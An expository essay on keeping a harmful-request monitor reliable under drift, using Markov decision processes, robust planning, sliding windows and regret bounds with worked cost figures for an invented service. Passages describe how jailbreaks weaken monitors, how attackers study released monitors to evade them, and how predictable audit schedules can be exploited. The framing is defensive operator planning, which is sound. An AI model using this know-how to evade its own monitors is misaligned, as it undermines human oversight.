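Suppose the weekly chance that a good monitor weakens rises from 10% to 30%, perhaps because a forum has started sharing new jailbreaks. The operator would see shorter gaps between a release and the next confirmed rise in misses. The best policy would still be to adapt a weakened monitor and retrain a failing one, even if good monitors weakened every week. But the expected cost when starting with a good monitor rises from 927 to about 2,600, so a budget based on the old figure would be far too small.

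The change does more damage when the operator can't observe the monitor's condition. Four weeks after a trusted release, the old rate implies a 66% chance that the monitor is still good, but the true chance is now 24%. If the operator then labels 100 requests just below the threshold and finds four misses, the old rate implies a 77% chance that the monitor is good, so the operator keeps it. The new rate implies a 37% chance, which makes adapting the better choice.

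If the drift alternates between a few known speeds, the operator can fix the model by adding the current speed to its state. This doesn't work for a speed that nobody has seen before, because the operator has no probabilities for it.

### When adaptation stops working

A repair that helps at first can do harm when it is used repeatedly. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied image classifiers that keep training on unlabelled inputs. On a standard sequence of corrupted images, one such method raised accuracy from 18.0% without adaptation to 27.3%. When the team repeated the sequence 20 times, accuracy averaged 7.9%.

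In this method, a "student" copy of the model learns from labels produced by a "teacher" copy, which is a running average of past students. The student's errors therefore enter the teacher and affect later labels. Freezing the teacher gave 28.8% on the short sequence and 31.3% on the long one. With a related method, a teacher that changed very slowly performed better than a frozen one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100, so even a long record of success did not show that the method was safe. The tests used severe corruptions and continuous self-training, so they provide little evidence about how quickly an occasional threshold reset would stop working.

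In the three-state example, suppose adapting a weakened monitor used to succeed 70% of the time and now succeeds 10%. The table gives the expected cost at several success rates for a monitor that starts in good condition.

| Success rate of adapting a weakened monitor | Adapt when weakened, retrain when failing | Retrain as soon as the monitor weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | **927** | 2,850 |
| 0.4 | **1,837** | 2,850 |
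| 0.2 | 2,874 | **2,850** |
| 0.1 | 3,651 | **2,850** |

At a success rate of 0.1, the best policy is to keep a good monitor and retrain a weakened or failing one. Under that policy, retraining a weakened monitor has an expected cost of 1,500 + 2,850 = 4,350, and leaving it alone for a week costs 4,483. If adapting succeeds with probability *p*, it costs

200 + *p* × 2,850 + (1 − *p*) × 4,483

This equals 4,350 when *p* is about 0.20, which is where the best policy switches.

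An operator who keeps following the old policy has an expected cost of about 3,650, while the outdated model still predicts 927. The old policy is now slightly worse than leaving a weakened monitor alone until it fails, which has an expected cost of 3,601.

The operator would see repairs that don't last and more monitors that go on to fail. Over the long run, retrainings would rise from 0.4 a year to about 2.5, and total losses from about 50 misses a week to about 210. The operator could detect the problem by comparing actual losses with the plan's forecast, but would detect it sooner from a run of failed repairs. The chance of three failed repairs in a row is 2.7% at the old success rate and 73% at the new one.

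If each adaptation makes the next one less effective, as in the image experiments, the operator can fix the Markov model by including in its state the number of adaptations since the last retraining. The success rate of adaptation is then a fixed function of that number. This doesn't help if adaptation becomes less effective for another reason, such as a new language model whose activations no longer separate harmful requests from benign ones.

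Once the operator stops adapting, they get no new evidence about whether adapting would work again. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, analyses this problem for repeated choices among options that may improve while unused. Even when results are nearly free of noise, the learner must still accept some loss to check the unused options. Zhang also shows, for a simple case, that a policy that loses little when nothing changes must lose more when an unused option improves. In the example, trying one adaptation on a weakened monitor leads to about 170 more misses than retraining it, if the success rate is still 0.1. A return to 0.7 would save about 1,900 misses, so an occasional trial makes sense. The operator can further reduce the extra misses by testing the repair on stored labelled traffic first.

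### When attackers respond to the monitor

Releasing a monitor can make it weaken faster, because people can then study it and learn to evade it. The catch rate would drop soon after each release, and the new misses would lack the features the latest monitor had learned to detect. Retraining would then help for less time. If attackers get around each replacement for a failing monitor within five days, retraining avoids only 150 × 5 = 750 misses, half the number needed to offset its cost.

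Adding the time since the last release to the state helps if attackers always respond at the same pace. But attackers learn, so the state would also have to include what they know, which the operator can't observe. A standard MDP solution also takes the same action whenever the same state recurs, so an attacker who notices that audits cover only Monday's traffic can wait until Tuesday. Auditing on random days removes this advantage, but an ordinary MDP gives no reason to randomise because it doesn't model an opponent who could learn the schedule.

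### When labels arrive late

If labels are slow, a state that contains only the latest audit result is no longer Markov, because what happens next also depends on recent actions that the result doesn't reflect. Suppose labels take two weeks and the operator adapts a weakened monitor. For the next two weeks, the labels that arrive still reflect the monitor's performance before the adaptation. A policy that uses only the latest audit result will adapt twice more, at a penalty of 400 misses, although the first adaptation had a 70% chance of success. Liebman's system and AMUSE avoid this problem by assuming that labelled data are available at every step.

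If the delay is known, the operator can fix this failure completely by adding to the state the actions taken since the period that the labels describe. With three possible actions, a two-week delay gives nine possible histories for each condition, and an eight-week delay gives 6,561. A belief state is more compact. The operator applies each label to the belief for the week in which the request arrived, then recalculates the later weeks using the known actions and the usual drift.

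Delayed labels are harder to correct for if the delay depends on the label. Reviewers may identify false alarms the same day, while some misses are discovered only months later through complaints. The monitor's performance in recent weeks then looks better than it was, which adds to the bias from labelling mostly flagged requests.

### When costs change

Costs are easier to track than drift because the operator sees staff rotas, training bills and new legal duties directly. A state with more variables can represent predictable changes in cost. Liebman and colleagues note that retraining is cheaper when few requests are arriving, so the retraining cost can depend partly on the size of the current batch. Regol and colleagues' formulation allows costs to vary, provided they are known.

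If costs change unexpectedly, the operator can enter the new ones and solve the problem again. Many changes won't affect the decision. If newer language models made each missed request more harmful, the cost of adapting or retraining would equal the harm from fewer misses. But a miss would have to become about nine times as harmful before the operator of the invented service should retrain a weakened monitor instead of adapting it. The new solution still assumes that today's costs will last, so it can't take into account that a cheaper training method is due next month, which might make it better to wait.

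### How little data there is

Even if the transition probabilities never changed, the operator could estimate them only roughly. Suppose the operator observes a good monitor at the start of 52 weeks, learns its true condition each time, and finds that it weakened in about 10% of them. The usual approximate 95% interval is

0.1 ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 52)

or about 0.02 to 0.18. Over this range, the expected cost of the same policy runs from about 190 to 1,620 misses. Halving the width of the interval would take four years of data, and the drift rate might well change in that time.

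The other probabilities are harder to estimate because the events are rarer. Under the original policy, a monitor needs adapting about seven times a year. If five of seven attempts succeed, an exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 29% to 96%. A monitor stays weakened after a repair only about twice a year, so the operator learns almost nothing about how often weakened monitors go on to fail.

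Some of these errors matter more than others. In the example, the choice of action depends on whether adaptation succeeds more than 20% of the time, but not on how often good monitors weaken. The operator should therefore use labels to check how often adaptation succeeds, for example by auditing the monitor immediately after each repair.

### Regime variables and sliding windows

If the transition probabilities switch between a few sets of values, a regime variable can represent which set applies. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe hidden-mode MDPs, in which an unobserved mode determines which of several ordinary MDPs currently applies. The operator assigns a probability to each mode and updates these probabilities with evidence, as with the monitor's condition.

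Suppose the operator allows for two regimes, in which adapting succeeds 70% or 10% of the time, and starts with a 5% chance of the worse one. Adapting is three times as likely to fail in the worse regime, so each failure triples the odds that the operator is in it. The probability of the worse regime is 59% after three failures in a row and 93% after five. If the operator averages each action's costs over the two regimes, retraining a weakened monitor becomes the better choice once this probability reaches 86%. This works well for a problem that the operator has anticipated, but the model now assumes that the list of regimes is complete and that the chance of switching between them is fixed. Regime changes are also even rarer than the events in the previous estimates.

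A sliding window needs no list of regimes. It estimates the probabilities from recent data only, so old conditions gradually drop out. Its length is hard to choose. A window of 13 good weeks has a one in four chance of containing no weakening, which would make the estimated drift rate zero. A quarter also contains fewer than two adaptations on average.

Sliding windows can also make every action look ineffective even though one of them would work at any given time. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) gives an example with two states and two actions. At any time, one action leads to the other state, but which one does so keeps switching. A learner that happens to use each action only while it does nothing will conclude that neither works. Similarly, a new threshold might fix the monitor after a model update, while retraining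 might be the right response to a new attack. An operator who tried each at the wrong time might conclude from the records that neither works.

Cheung and colleagues correct for this with extra optimism. Their algorithm considers transition probabilities further from the recorded averages than sampling error alone would justify, then acts on the most favourable ones. As a result, it tries actions that look useless in the records. On a live monitor, a wrong guess means more missed attacks, so an operator should test such actions in simulation or on stored traffic first.

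### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces each exact probability with a range and chooses the action that does best in the worst case. Lecarpentier and Rachelson credit the framework to Iyengar's work of 2005. For costs, the Bellman equation becomes

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of max over P in the allowed set of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

If the success rate of adapting a weakened monitor is allowed to range from 0.1 to 0.7, the robust policy, which is based on the worst case of 0.1, is to retrain as soon as the monitor weakens. Compared with the original policy, this results in about 800 fewer misses if the true rate is 0.1 but about 1,900 more if it is 0.7. It reduces misses on average only if the probability that the rate is 0.1 rather than 0.7 exceeds about 71%. An operator might still prefer it to limit the worst-case loss, but this caution can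 add many misses when the range is wide.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson narrow the range by assuming a limit on how fast the probabilities can change. If the success rate is known to be 0.7 today and can fall by at most 0.05 a week, it will take at least ten weeks to reach 0.2. Adapting is therefore still right this week, and the operator can plan again next week. Their algorithm, RATS (Risk-Averse Tree-Search), searches possible actions and outcomes while assuming conditions get worse as fast as the limit allows.

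One test of RATS used a grid in which an agent could cross either of two bridges, and one or both became slippery over time. RATS started towards the longer crossing, while a planner that treated present conditions as permanent took the shorter one. That planner did better than RATS when the shorter crossing stayed safe and worse when it became slippery. Over the worst 5% of runs, RATS had the best average result, beating even a planner that was given the bridges' future changes, because that planner maximised the average over all runs. The computation RATS needs also grows quickly as it searches further ahead. With three states and three actions, looking six steps ahead gives about 530,000 possible end points.

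This method assumes an accurate model of present conditions, which a safety operator can't get from seven adaptations a year. It also assumes a limit on how fast conditions change, but a new jailbreak can exceed any reasonable limit overnight.

### What a variation budget promises

Researchers studying learning in changing environments often limit the total amount of change instead. Cheung and colleagues call this limit a variation budget. They find the largest change in any expected reward between each step and the next, then add these changes up to get *B*_r. They do the same for transition distributions to get *B*_p. The fall in adaptation's success from 0.7 to 0.1 would add about 1.1 to *B*_p.

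They measure performance by dynamic regret, which is how much less reward the learner earns than the best long-run policy for the conditions at each step. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability the regret over *T* steps is at most

*D* × (*B*_r + *B*_p + 1)^(1/4) × *S*^(2/3) × *A*^(1/2) × *T*^(3/4)

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions, and *D* is the diameter, the longest expected time the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another. If the budget stays fixed, regret grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

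For the invented service, the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. Getting from good to failing takes 15 weeks on average, 10 to weaken and 5 more to fail, so *D* is 15. With three states, three actions, 52 weekly decisions and no change at all, the formula gives a regret bound of about 1,050. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible regret in a year is 52. The bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 8.5 million weeks, or more than 160,000 years. Until then, the guarantee doesn't rule out even the worst case, though the algorithm may do much better than that.

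More data would not remove all of the limitations:

- The bound covers total regret, so a long period of good performance can offset a disastrous week.
- Regret is relative to the available actions. If none of them would catch a new attack, the operator can have no regret while the service misses hundreds of requests a day.
- The theory assumes that conditions change independently of the learner's policy, which excludes attackers who respond to the monitor.
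- The learner must observe its reward after every step, but nobody observes most misses.

The total amount of change also has to grow more slowly than time. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents, states this condition for its own regret bound. Under steady drift, even the best possible learner's regret grows in proportion to time (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024, *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*). A budget on total change also doesn't distinguish constant drift from drift that suddenly speeds up. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) treats these separately, but recent work such as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) still relies on a budget.

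Some methods don't need to know the budget in advance. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents the best-known one, MASTER, which restarts learning when its tests detect a change. Its regret grows at the best possible rate in most of the settings the paper studies. But Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that its tests can't detect anything in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, or about 24 million years of weekly decisions. Until then, it behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. In their simulations of simpler problems with abrupt changes, MASTER consistently did worse than methods that restart when a quickest change detection test, such as CUSUM, detects a change.

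### The case for a simple rule with a fallback

If the probabilities are this uncertain, a simple rule may do nearly as well as an optimal plan. Under one such rule, the operator retrains a failing monitor at once but adapts a weakened one up to a set number of times in a row. If the monitor is still weakened at the weekly check after the last adaptation, the operator retrains it. The table gives the expected cost when the monitor starts in the good state.

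| Rule for a weakened monitor | Adapting succeeds 70% of the time | Adapting succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt without limit | 927 | 3,651 |
| Adapt at most twice in a row, then retrain | 1,075 | 3,319 |
| Adapt at most once, then retrain | 1,444 | 3,144 |
| Retrain immediately | 2,850 | 2,850 |

A limit of two results in about 150 more misses than the original policy when adaptation works and about 330 fewer when it doesn't. The operator can follow this rule without estimating any probability or noticing that the success rate has changed.

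Experiments with self-adapting image classifiers support using simple rules. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested seven published adaptation methods on long streams of images whose corruptions changed gradually. Six eventually became less accurate than a model that never adapted, and the seventh did too on a different type of network. Resetting an adapting model to its original state every 1,000 steps gave the best average accuracy across their benchmarks, at 37.9%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier method and 20.5% without adaptation.

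For a monitor, a fallback can serve as the reset and limit the loss when a plan goes wrong. Using the earlier figures, human review reduces the weekly loss from a failing monitor from 1,050 misses to the equivalent of 420, regardless of why the monitor failed.

The objection to a simple rule is that it makes the same assumptions as the MDP without stating them. If the success rate is either 0.7 or 0.1 and doesn't change, a limit of two adaptations is better than no limit only if the chance that the rate is 0.1 is above 31%. An operator who adopts the limit to reduce average losses is assuming that it is, even if they have never estimated it. Press and colleagues also had to choose their reset interval of 1,000 steps, and did so by testing on separate types of corruption. Resetting worked because the original model was always a reasonable starting point, which would not be true of a monitor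 trained under a policy that the company has since revised.

The fallback limits the loss only if the reviewers can handle the volume and recognise the new kind of harm, and if an audit finds the failure in time to start the review. The operator can write these conditions beside the rule, along with the minimum success rate that makes adapting worthwhile, and check them after every failed repair.
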